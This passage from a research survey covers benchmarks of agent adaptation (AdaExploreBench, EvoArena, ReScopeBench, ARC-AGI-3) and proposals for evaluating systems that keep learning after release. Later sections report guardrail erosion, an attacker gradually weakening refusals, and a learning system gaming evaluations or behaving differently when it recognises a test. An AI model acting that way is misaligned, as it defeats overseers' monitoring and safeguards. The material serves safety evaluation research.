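The change always replaces one relevant factor and reverses the effect of another. In the planning problem, a machine's forecast downtime replaces its expected recovery time. A rising output trend, which used to call for milder action, now calls for stronger action. Labour hours have the same effect as before.

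Once the old cases are deleted, an agent can't learn the rule just by rereading its record, so it has to work out what it doesn't know and design probes to find out. But it can still tell from a run of poor payoffs that something is wrong, much as the refund assistant can from a rejected payment.

The main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for actions that are nearly as good as the best one. Each payoff is rescaled so that the worst action in a case counts as 0 and the best as 1. If p is the agent's average and b is the average from choosing at random, then

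CA = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Random choice scores 0% and perfect choice 100%. To measure change recognition, the testers ask the agent just before the change, and again at the end, which factors matter and in which direction. They use the F1 score to compare the differences between the two answers with the true changes (one factor removed, one added and one reversed). They keep the questions and answers out of the agent's later context to avoid giving it hints.

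The table shows these results, along with calibrated accuracy under three control conditions. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Standard test | No change | Old cases kept | Probing compulsory | Change recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 67.3 | – | – | – | 63.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
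| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 | 25.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 | 6.3 |

Wang and colleagues report that removing the change adds 6.2 points on average and keeping the old cases adds 9.4. These figures match the averages for six of the seven models with control runs, excluding Qwen3.5-9B. With all seven included, the average gains are 5.3 and 10.3 points. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, had no control runs.

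### Why the test needs a version without the change

An agent can do badly on the standard test because it never learned the first rule or because it learned that rule and failed to give it up. The control, in which the rule never changes, distinguishes these cases. Llama-3.1-8B scores about the same on both versions, so its problem is learning any rule at all. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores almost 15 points lower when the rule changes. It beats GPT-6 Sol by five points on the control but trails it by nine on the standard test. A developer who used only the control would therefore pick the wrong model for a changing environment, while one who used only the standard test would not know that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is better at learning a fixed rule.

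The overall score is also a poor measure of how much an agent adapted. By design, the change alters the best action in half of the later cases. An agent that knew the first rule from the start and never updated it would choose the best action every time before the change and half the time afterwards, or about 75% of the time overall. Gemini-3.8-Flash chose the best action 69.5% of the time. No real agent could know the rule in advance, but one that learned it well before the change could still get a high overall score without adapting at all.

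GPT-6 Sol gains only 0.6 points in the control, where the rule stays the same. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model already performing near its ceiling for an unchanging rule. But in the standard test, its accuracy drops when the rule changes and stays below its earlier level until the end, so it should have scored clearly higher in the control. It also explored less in the control, with 57 distinct probes per episode compared with 99 in the standard test, so the control may understate how much the rule change reduced its accuracy.

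A control in which the environment stays the same could also reveal false alarms, such as the refund assistant that stops granting refunds because the payment system broke down for an hour. But in the control the testers ask about the rule only at the end of the episode, so the results don't show how often an agent reports a change that never happened. The testers could fix this by also asking halfway through.

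The other two controls help explain why the agents struggle. When old cases stay in the context, six of the seven models improve, so they can use more evidence than their own probes usually provide. The seventh, Qwen3.8-27B, gets worse. It makes 17 probes per episode instead of 42 and almost never repeats an old probe after the change, so it may be relying on cases that the change has made misleading. Compulsory probing raises the average number of probes from about 43 to 63 without improving the average score. Wang and colleagues infer that the agents choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly.

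### What agents miss when a rule changes

Six of the eight models scored high enough before the change for a drop to show. In the first batch after it, their scores fell by 26.9 points on average, and over the last two batches they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. In 36% of all episodes, the agent described the rule in exactly the same way before the change and at the end.

Agents noticed replaced factors more often than reversed ones, correctly identifying 34% of the removals and additions but only 11% of the reversals. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal only if the agent had the factor's direction right both before and after the change. But one episode suggests that agents can also keep old beliefs despite contrary evidence.

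In the planning problem, GPT-6 Sol identified all three factors and their directions before the change. After the change, it sent two probes that differed only in the output trend. Raising the trend from −1 to +1 increased the payoff of overtime from −0.08 to 0.12 and reduced the payoff of moving the order within its line from 0.67 to 0.51. A higher trend now favoured stronger action, so the probes showed that the trend's effect had reversed. GPT-6 Sol still chose the strongest action for an order with a sharply negative trend, where moving the order within its line was best. At the end, it reported the new factor correctly but gave the old direction for the trend.

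Repeating a probe from before a rule change is a good way to detect the change, because any difference in payoff must come from the rule. Models tended to recognise changes better in episodes where they repeated more old probes (a pooled within-model correlation of 0.37). Across models, the relationship is weaker after accounting for the total amount of probing. Gemini-3.8-Flash repeated fewer old probes per episode than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (10 versus 16) but recognised far more of the changes.

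### Chains of versions and what their scores measure

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, work with more familiar tasks. They turn single tasks into chains of versions, in which the goal or setting persists while the conditions around it change. There are three kinds of chain:

- **Terminal tasks.** 89 command-line tasks each come in four or five versions. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on the same port, but the deployment method, file path, permissions and branch policy change.
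- **Software tasks.** 50 chains of 5 to 15 steps follow real changes to 12 code projects. At each step the agent has to meet a new requirement.
- **Preference questions.** 505 multiple-choice questions test whether an assistant has followed a user's changing tastes through conversations averaging about 175,000 tokens. For example, a user likes strenuous hikes, avoids them after an injury, and later takes up gentle walks.

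Agents get 39.6% of individual steps right, averaged over eight models and the three subsets. The table also shows chain accuracy and the effect of a memory method called EvoMem.

| Subset | Steps | Steps with EvoMem | Chains | Chains with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

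Chain scores would be lower even if the environment didn't change, though Xu and colleagues take them as a sign that agents are unreliable when it keeps evolving. If an agent succeeds at 80% of steps and its results are independent, it completes a chain of five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With the same success rate, it would be just as likely to succeed on all five attempts at a single unchanged task.

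In the terminal results, agents complete many more chains than they would if their success on each version were independent. GPT-5.5 gets 62.8% of versions right, so it would complete about 10% of five-step chains under independence, but it completes 31.8%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gets 53.8% of versions right and completes 39.3% of chains, compared with less than 5% under independence. Versions of the same task presumably share much of their difficulty, so an agent that can solve one can often solve them all. Gemini-3.1-Pro solves fewer versions than GPT-5.5 but completes more chains because its failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. To find out whether change causes the failures, a tester would need chains of repeated, unchanged tasks as a control.

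Chain scores also mean different things in the three subsets. A terminal chain counts only if the agent solves every version. A software chain's score is the share of the chain that the agent completes before its first failure. The preference questions form 313 chains, so at least 121 chains must contain just one question. The step and chain scores are identical for those single-question chains, which helps explain why the two averages are so close.

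### What full instructions leave to test

Each terminal version is a separate task with its own instructions, files and tests, and nothing changes while the agent works on it. The baseline agent keeps no memory between versions, so if version three moves the output file, the agent has no old location to unlearn. Reordering the versions wouldn't change its expected score.

The terminal baseline therefore measures how well an agent handles many variants of a task. This is closer to robustness than to adaptation, as with the refund assistant that reads the current policy page before every answer. The result still matters to users, since a good agent should follow the current instructions whatever they are. The terminal versions are like the fresh items of a refreshed benchmark, but because they share a history, they also allow a stricter test. The tester would keep one agent and its notes throughout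 the chain, and leave the changed detail out of the instructions so that the agent has to discover it from an error message or a file.

The software tasks come closer to this, because the agent works with code that contains earlier changes. After each step, however, the testers apply the project's real update instead of the agent's. This keeps one early mistake from spoiling every later step, but it also means that the agent never has to build on its own changes.

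### Notes that lose the past and notes that keep it

An agent that keeps notes can still update them badly. Xu and colleagues describe a failure they call state collapse, in which a memory keeps only the latest version of each fact and so loses older versions that still apply somewhere. For example, the refund assistant might serve two branches, only one of which cuts its limit from thirty days to fourteen. If the assistant overwrites the old limit in its notes, it will refuse valid refunds at the other branch and have no record of why it changed the note.

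EvoMem addresses this by keeping a history of changes alongside the ordinary memory, much as programmers keep a history of their code. Whenever an update revises an existing note, EvoMem stores:

1. the time of the update,
2. the old and new text,
3. a summary of the change and the reason for it,
4. the evidence that prompted it.

When a new question arrives, the agent retrieves both its current notes and any past changes that seem relevant.

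Averaged over the three subsets, EvoMem adds 1.5 points per step and 3.7 per chain. Its gain of 2.4 points per step on the terminal tasks may not come from the history of changes, because the baseline there had no lasting memory of any kind. On tasks where EvoMem retrieved no example of a past change, it scored 3.1 points above the baseline. The gain was 6.5 points where it did retrieve one, but the baseline already solved 87% of those tasks, so they were unusually easy. The comparison is fairer on the preference questions, where the baseline has an ordinary memory and EvoMem adds 1.7 points.

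*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) directly examines the notes that agents write. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 18 simulated applications, including a cinema booking service and a student registration system, each with a stream of 16 to 32 tasks. The agent gets a goal and a description of its tools, but has to discover where things are and which rules apply. It starts each task in a new conversation but can read the notes it saved earlier. One to three times per stream, something changes without notice. For example, a directory may move while the rules for using it stay the same.

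Using most tools draws on a limited budget, so an agent can't rediscover everything for each task. Every model also goes through each stream a second time, with its notes erased after every task. The table shows five of the 20 models. The three middle columns are average task scores out of 100. The last column gives the share of required updates that the agent had correctly written down by the end of the first task affected by a change.

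| Model | Notes wiped | Notes kept | First task after a change | Updates recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.1 | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |

Keeping notes raised the average score of most of the 20 models by more than 40 points, though two Qwen3.5 models gained less than two. With notes kept, every model scored below its own average on the first task after a change. The run with wiped notes had the same tasks and changes, so comparing the two runs controls for the possibility that those tasks were harder. When the location of resources changed, the advantage of keeping notes shrank by 36 points between the last task before the change and the first one after it, but almost fully recovered three tasks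 later. When the change affected which tools could do a job, the initial loss was similar, but the advantage was still nearly nine points smaller three tasks later. The two kinds of change occurred in different applications, so this isn't a clean comparison.

To see what went wrong, Huang and colleagues examined the saved notes in 487 cases where an agent had correctly recorded everything that was about to change, along with something that would remain true. The notes contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after four. The agents kept about 90% of what was still true. Outdated entries left in the notes were a bigger problem here than valid entries lost in an update.

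An agent can also handle a change well but fail to write it down. After a change, GPT-5.5 used more rounds of tool calls than before but made slightly fewer attempts to edit its notes. Such an agent may complete the task but have to solve the same problem again next time. A tester who looked only at task scores would miss this until the budget ran short. One weakness of the saved-notes measure is that GPT-6 Astra judged all 20 models' notes, including its own.

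Of these benchmarks, ReScopeBench comes closest to the test needed for the refund example, because the same agent returns to the same place with its own notes after a period in which they were correct. The run with wiped notes shows how useful the notes are. ReScopeBench still lacks an unchanging stream, which would show how much of an agent's rechecking is unnecessary.

### Learning an environment that stays the same

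Many benchmarks of learning from experience never change the environment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways for an agent to learn from its past attempts. It can reread them or train its own parameters on them. In terms of the levels of continual learning, the saved attempts act as a store that lasts from task to task.

They tested one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks from four fixed environments: a code project, a set of simulated everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at each new task, which are scored before it learns from them. The figures below are average success rates. The rereading column shows the best of four methods for choosing which attempts to keep.

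| Training of parameters | Without rereading | With rereading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 49.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Self-distillation | 27.1% | 49.0% |

Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average for that task. In self-distillation, the model learns to imitate the answers it would give after seeing a successful attempt or feedback on its own attempt. Rereading gave by far the largest gain. Adding reinforcement learning helped under all four methods of choosing attempts, while self-distillation helped under two and hurt under the other two.

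The tasks come in random order from environments that stay the same, so the agent never has to notice a change. Agents that reread past attempts made fewer lookups and often skipped checks specific to the current task, which is relevant to agents that do have to notice changes. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted an answer without running any queries first. Reinforcement learning largely restored those queries without bringing back the unnecessary lookups in the other environments. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores.

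Skipping a familiar lookup mostly saves time in a fixed environment, but if the environment can change, that lookup may be how the agent would detect the change. Over a long stable period, an agent could therefore learn to drop habits it will need once the environment changes. Running the same streams with an unannounced change near the end would test this.

ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, also tests first learning. It places an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Like the refund assistant newly installed in a different shop, the agent has no earlier rule to give up. To test adaptation, the tester could let an agent master a game, silently change what one of the controls does, and then have the agent play again.

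Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen quickly. The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 0.5% for the best leading model when the benchmark came out in March. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), also from the Foundation, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes observations to the model and manages its history. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so its score is the one to use for comparing models. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. Both runs used the same model, so the 37-point gap shows how much the handling of past observations can matter. Testers therefore have to state whether a score belongs to a model or to a whole system.

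*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) likewise tests how well agents learn from experience in unfamiliar environments. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) gives agents a stream of workplace tasks in which they need to draw general strategies from earlier tasks to avoid repeating mistakes. Continual Learning Bench, as Mirtaheri and colleagues describe it, compares an agent that keeps its experience with the same model without any. This shows whether experience helps, but an agent can benefit from experience without noticing that some of it is out of date.

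### Whether the changes can be anticipated

These benchmarks barely reward an agent for expecting a change. In AdaExploreBench, the rule changes once per episode, at one of three points, and the agent gets no cue about which. An agent that kept notes between episodes could learn that the change usually comes about halfway through, but the agent starts each episode with no memory of earlier ones. It can still prepare without predicting when the change will come, by saving a few informative probes to repeat later.

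Performance falls at the changes at tasks 9 and 17 in ReScopeBench's 24-task streams. The even spacing suggests a schedule, but by task 17 an agent has seen only one earlier change, which is too little to establish a pattern. To test whether agents anticipate changes, evaluators could repeat the interval many times within a stream and compare the results with those from streams with irregular intervals.

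A capable programmer might foresee the next requirement and write code that makes it easier to add, but EvoArena's software chains don't reward this. Each step tests only the current requirement, and the project's real update then replaces the agent's work, so any preparation is lost.

The preference questions come closest to the anticipation standard. About a quarter of them ask the agent to extend a sequence of changes in a user's tastes, typically from six pieces of evidence. EvoMem's results on these questions are mixed, although its record of past changes should help most here. In one breakdown it raised accuracy from 46.6% to 51.7%, but with GPT-5.5 it lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 46.6%. The questions are also a limited test of foresight, because the same people wrote both the history and the right answer. A good score means that the agent extends a story as its writers intended,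 which may differ from what a real person would do next.

### How far invented changes resemble real ones

The software chains seem the most realistic, because they consist of changes that developers made for their own reasons, kept in their original order. However, 82% of the steps involve the programming language Go, and the 493 steps reuse only 145 different updates. The terminal versions began as plans made with help from AI agents, and almost half of their changes concern the location or format of inputs and outputs. Huang and colleagues based their simulated applications on public documentation and then chose the changes themselves.

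Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate 40 episodes for plausibility on a five-point scale. The situations averaged 4.95, the replaced factors 4.56 and the reversed effects 4.09. These ratings show that such changes could happen, but not that they are typical. Real changes rarely follow rules that make one factor disappear as another reverses, or that make the best action change in half of all cases. The feedback is also unusually complete. After a probe, the agent sees the reward each of the four actions would have produced, whereas the refund assistant sees only the outcome of the refund it submitted.

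How often the environment changes matters as much as what changes. Every episode in the standard version of AdaExploreBench and every stream in ReScopeBench contains a change, so an agent that always suspects one would be right in all of them. The ReScopeBench budgets discourage constant rechecking, but the right amount of rechecking depends on how often things change in deployment. At the refund shop's costs, for instance, checking before every task is worthwhile only if more than one task in 30 brings a change. A tester could estimate the rate from a company's record of policy updates or a project's commit history, and include enough unchanged streams to match it.

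## Evaluating systems that go on learning after release

An agent that keeps notes is a slightly different system after every task, so a test done at release may not describe the agent people are using months later. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights update whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and can exploit security flaws only to a limited extent. Over the next six months, it works with security researchers and picks up their techniques. Programmers also object to its refusals, often with a legitimate reason, so it learns to refuse less often. Neither finding is still true, though nobody attacked CodeBot and its developer never released a new version.

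Pacchiardi and colleagues extend the argument to systems that learn through their context or stored notes, and add that each copy changes differently. If a thousand shops install the same refund assistant in January, they may have a thousand different assistants by December. In traditional research on continual learning, a system learns a sequence of well-defined tasks, so researchers can repeat every test after each step. When a general-purpose assistant learns separately for each user, there are too many versions and tasks to repeat every test.

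### State, profile and trajectory

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe learning as a change in the system's internal state z, which holds its context, notes and parameters. After each turn, an update mechanism U produces the next state from the current one, the input x, the system's output y and the feedback r:

new z = U(z, x, y, r)

The state is too detailed to evaluate directly, and the notes of one assistant aren't comparable with the parameters of another. Psychologists face a similar problem and describe a person by a few lasting traits instead of a full life history. The equivalent for an AI system is its behavioural profile, which consists of its capabilities (what it can do, such as planning or helping with chemistry) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or answering honestly). The behavioural trajectory is how this profile changes over turns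 and sessions.

The profile leaves out the particular facts the system has stored, as well as its tools and permissions. The shop's new fourteen-day limit is one such fact, so the refund assistant could adapt perfectly to every change in the shop's terms without its profile changing. Measuring the profile therefore can't replace a test of adaptation, but it does show what else changed while the assistant was learning.

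Trajectories are harder to study when a system's outputs affect its later inputs. If the refund assistant becomes curt, customers may write angrier messages, which it then learns from. An agent that chooses its own next tool call affects its later inputs even more directly. A tester who replayed a fixed list of messages would miss both effects.

### Separating wanted from unwanted change

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe five ways in which learning can go wrong.

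| Change | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail degradation | Safeguards erode | Some long conversations lead models to comply with harmful requests |
| Propensity cross-contamination | Changing one tendency changes another | Rewarding a "nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often |
| Unbalanced specialisation | One skill grows at the expense of others | Models forget old skills after further training in a narrow field |
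| Cross-domain transfer | A gain in one skill improves an unrelated one | Adding code to training data improved reasoning in ordinary language |
| Capability degradation | Skills decline over many turns or sessions | Accuracy falls when the context gets very long |

Only the examples of guardrail and capability degradation come from systems learning in use. The other three come from deliberate training by developers, and the researchers infer that learning from experience could have similar effects. The inference is plausible, but it is still unknown how often such changes happen in use.

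Ordinary use can cause these changes, but an attacker could also cause them deliberately, for example by sending a series of harmless-looking chemistry questions that gradually weaken a system's refusals. How easy the damage is to repair depends on how the system learns. Barez points out that a developer can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The weights also hold the safety training, so new learning can overwrite it.

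A simple measure of change is the share of requests on which two versions of a system choose different outcomes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, defines it as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. Suppose a tester has stored 1,000 requests. After the shop cuts its limit, one copy of the assistant correctly refuses 40 of them that it used to approve. Another copy keeps approving those 40 but starts refusing 40 refunds for faulty kettles, which the shop still owes. D is 4% for both. *RADE* therefore treats a value above zero as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, and recommends scoring correctness as well.

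For a system that learns continuously, the tester also needs to compare each version with the original release. If 1% of outcomes change between consecutive measurements, no single comparison looks alarming, but after 30 measurements up to 30% of outcomes may differ from those at release.

The stored requests should also include some whose right answer depends on current conditions, such as refunds on twenty-day-old purchases, and others whose right answer stays the same, such as a request for another customer's address. The tester has to update the answer key for the first kind when the shop changes its terms. For the second kind, any change in the system's answers is unwanted, however much the environment has changed.

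### Many histories, with pauses for measurement

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to study trajectories before release in what they call a sandbox, and then use the results to forecast them after release:

1. Evaluators start many copies of the system and take each one through a long history of sessions. They can script the inputs, simulate users who react to the system's outputs, or let the system choose what to do next.
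2. After each output, the copy receives feedback from a rule, from a real or simulated person, or from its own reflection. It learns through the same mechanisms it will have in use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators suspend learning and measure the copy's profile with benchmarks and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour.
4. Learning resumes, and the series of measurements traces the copy's trajectory.
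5. The evaluators train a monitor on the records from all the copies. Given a state and the interactions to come, it predicts the later profile and how uncertain that prediction is.
6. After release, the monitor forecasts how each deployed copy will change and warns when a copy is heading for trouble or becoming hard to predict.

If a system kept learning during tests, the tests would become part of its experience. Barez warns that it could then learn to pass evaluations instead of learning to be safe. For an assistant that learns through notes, the tester can save the notes, give each test question to a fresh copy of the assistant with those notes, and then discard the copy. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system might still recognise the sandbox as a test and behave differently there.

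The sandbox can show how likely ordinary use is to lead to a bad profile, and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one. Even a modest version takes a lot of computation. With 200 histories, 25 pauses in each and 500 questions per pause, the system has to answer 2.5 million test questions, in addition to everything it does between pauses. The paper is a position paper and reports no results from such a sandbox.

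In this proposal, the evaluator monitors the assistant and predicts how it will change. The anticipation standard instead gives the refund assistant credit for preparing for new terms on 1 March. The evaluator's ability to predict the assistant is unrelated to the assistant's ability to adapt, since a frozen assistant is very easy to forecast but never adapts. A system that is easy to forecast is easier to supervise, but the forecast doesn't measure how well the system keeps up with the world.

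Existing tools, such as filters that block harmful outputs, may not provide enough supervision for a system that goes on learning. Developers calibrate their monitors on the released version, so a monitor may miss behaviour that the system acquired later, or detect it only once the harm has begun. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that filters will remain useful for plainly harmful text.

### Forecasting when a model will switch

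Pacchiardi and colleagues cite *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a monitor for in-context learning. In that paper, the researchers gave a language model up to 128 example questions about whether it would say a certain statement, each already answered as a particular persona would. The five personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers then measured the probability that the model's next answer would also match the persona.

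In some runs, they also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that pushed it towards or away from the persona. They treat both influences as changes in how strongly the model "believes" that it should act as the persona:

log odds of a matching answer = a·m + b + γN^(1 − α)

N is the number of examples, and b is the model's leaning before it sees any. γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes later ones count less. m is the strength of the steering and a is its effect. The model becomes more likely to match the persona than not when the log odds reach zero, which happens at

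N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1 − α))

Suppose there is no steering, b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Then N* is 4², or 16 examples.

| Examples seen | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a matching answer | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A tester who stopped after four examples would see the persona's answer about one time in eight. After 25 examples, it would appear almost three times in four. A forecast of N* would let the tester anticipate this increase.

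The formula fitted the data closely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 on held-out data, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the switch point N* was 0.97. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation for the probabilities was 0.98.

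These results are weaker evidence for trajectory forecasting than they appear. Bigelow and colleagues held out some steering strengths, not later points in a conversation. The formula's prediction for 100 examples at one strength could therefore be based on results for 100 examples at other strengths. Forecasting a trajectory would require fitting the formula to, say, the first 30 examples and predicting the next 70. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so forecasts that were all ten points too high could still have a correlation of 1.

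The histories were also simple. Every example favoured the same persona, and the model's own answers had no effect on what it saw next. The researchers fitted the formula to average behaviour and note that it covers only a choice between two concepts. It also fails under very strong steering, when the model's answers approach chance. The study does show that an abrupt change in behaviour can follow a regular curve, as it must do to be forecast.

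### Small differences that grow

Forecasting works only if similar states and experiences lead to similar profiles. In a chaotic system they don't, because tiny differences grow exponentially. Meteorologists understand the equations behind the weather well, but they can't forecast it far ahead because they can't measure the atmosphere precisely enough.

Suppose the gap between two copies of an assistant doubles with every session. After ten sessions, a gap of 0.001 grows to about 1. If evaluators measured the starting state a thousand times more precisely, they could forecast only about ten sessions further.

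Pacchiardi and colleagues think that learning AI systems could amplify small differences, because the operations that mix text in the context, manage stored notes or update parameters are complicated and nonlinear. Randomness in the outputs doesn't remove the problem, since random systems can also amplify small differences. Users' reactions might make a system more or less stable. All of this is argument by analogy, and the researchers say that experiments must settle how common and severe the problem is.

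To look for sensitivity to small differences, a tester could take two copies of the system through the same sessions, with one word changed in one message, and measure their profiles at each pause. The tester should give both copies the same random numbers, because otherwise chance differences in their outputs could explain a gap. A single pair that ends up far apart then proves that small differences can matter. Even a thousand pairs that stay close together would not rule out sensitivity, because the tester would have to show that no state the system can reach is sensitive in this way, and a finite set of runs covers only some of those states.

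### End states that testing never reached

A system may also have several attractors, which are regions it moves towards and then stays in. Which one it reaches depends on where it starts and what happens to it. For example, if the refund assistant responds to an hour-long payment breakdown by noting that the shop no longer gives refunds, it never submits another refund and so never gets evidence that the note is wrong. Copies that don't encounter a breakdown keep giving valid refunds. Both behaviours are stable, but a sandbox without a simulated breakdown would reveal only the second.

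Pacchiardi and colleagues give similar reasons to expect several attractors at every level of continual learning. Stored notes influence what a system retrieves and so can reinforce themselves, long conversations can lock in a behavior, and training can settle at many sets of parameters. A single run that ends in a new place proves that another attractor exists, but ruling out others would require knowing where every possible history leads.

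A finite set of runs can still put an upper bound on how common a bad outcome is likely to be. Suppose 300 simulated histories all end well. If 1% of histories ended badly, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A rate just below 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 bad outcomes among 100,000 users. The estimate assumes that the simulated histories are a fair sample of real ones, so it doesn't cover attackers, who look for histories that such a sample would rarely include.

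The two obstacles can occur separately or together, and if one pair of copies diverges, that doesn't show which obstacle caused it. Two nearly identical copies can also diverge because they started on opposite sides of the boundary between two attractors, even if the system is predictable everywhere else.

### Designing systems that stay predictable

Since testing alone can't rule out either obstacle, Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that developers choose learning methods that make both less likely. One option is a contractive update rule, under which differences between two copies shrink as they go through the same experiences. If each update shrinks the gap by 10%, it falls to about a tenth of its size after 22 updates. The effect of any single experience fades at the same rate, so a contractive assistant would recover from the misleading hour of rejected refunds but gradually lose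 a correct lesson that later experience didn't repeat.

A system that seeks novelty will visit states that a tester might otherwise never see, but small differences between copies will grow faster. A system that tries to avoid surprises will be more stable but may settle into a state that is hard to leave, like the assistant that stops submitting refunds and so never gets an unexpected rejection.

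Developers can also limit learning directly. "Gated adaptation" stops a system from accumulating more experience than evaluators can reliably forecast. RDumb, the image classifier that resets every 1,000 steps, works similarly, but its purpose is to prevent collapse. Circuit-breakers pause or undo learning when a monitor detects that the system is becoming unpredictable or entering unfamiliar territory. They can work without an accurate long-range forecast, as long as the monitor can detect when its own forecasts have become unreliable.

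Barez suggests looking inside the model as well. If researchers knew which internal features implement refusals, they could check after every update whether those features were still there, and might notice a loss before the model's behaviour changed. But current methods for finding such features assume the model stays the same. He also proposes keeping logs of what a system has learned and separating the parts that learn from the parts that implement its safeguards.

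One possible objection is that no general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this may be true and argue that only experiments on current systems can settle it. Another objection is that nobody can fully test language-model agents before release anyway, because users keep building new kinds of agent around the same model. The researchers answer that studying trajectories is part of the solution.

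They also consider the view that developers already do this work through red-teaming and test fine-tuning before release, which explore what a model could become. The aims are similar, but a monitor also uses the experiences of a particular deployed copy, and this information doesn't exist before release.

### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Sandbox results apply to a deployed assistant only if it started as the system that the evaluators tested. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an audit presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, examined the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting companies for this link between tested and deployed systems. None documented all three parts of it: a named version of the evaluated system, a user-visible identifier for the version being served, and an account of which changes trigger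 a new evaluation. The audit also included four small tests of deployed systems, one of which repeated the same requests over 30 days. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the host, the language and the date, but the researchers couldn't use the documentation to trace the differences to a cause.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar result for nine developers that offer their models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software use them.

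| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to request a fixed version | 5 |
| A list showing which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way for outsiders to match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Six of the nine developers also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in their terms of service, which can discourage outsiders from checking for changes. This gap is technically avoidable. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can confirm that the version being served is identical to the one tested. Abraham and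 Bucknall measured what developers disclose, so a low score isn't evidence that a developer secretly changed anything. One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence.

Outsiders can detect some changes without the developer's help. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) shows that outsiders can monitor a served model cheaply and regularly by tracking the probabilities it assigns to its next words, even though these vary slightly between identical requests. The method doesn't show whether a change was an improvement, and because it covers only the tester's own account, it would miss what an assistant has learned from another user.

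A tester with access to the original version can separate the effects of a silent update from those of the system's own learning. Suppose an assistant refused 98% of harmful requests at release and now refuses 80%. The tester gives the assistant's current notes to a copy of the original version and runs the current version with no notes. If the original version with the notes refuses 81% and the current version without them refuses 97%, the notes caused most of the decline. The comparison is impossible if the provider didn't keep the original version or can't identify it.

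### Rules for changes planned in advance

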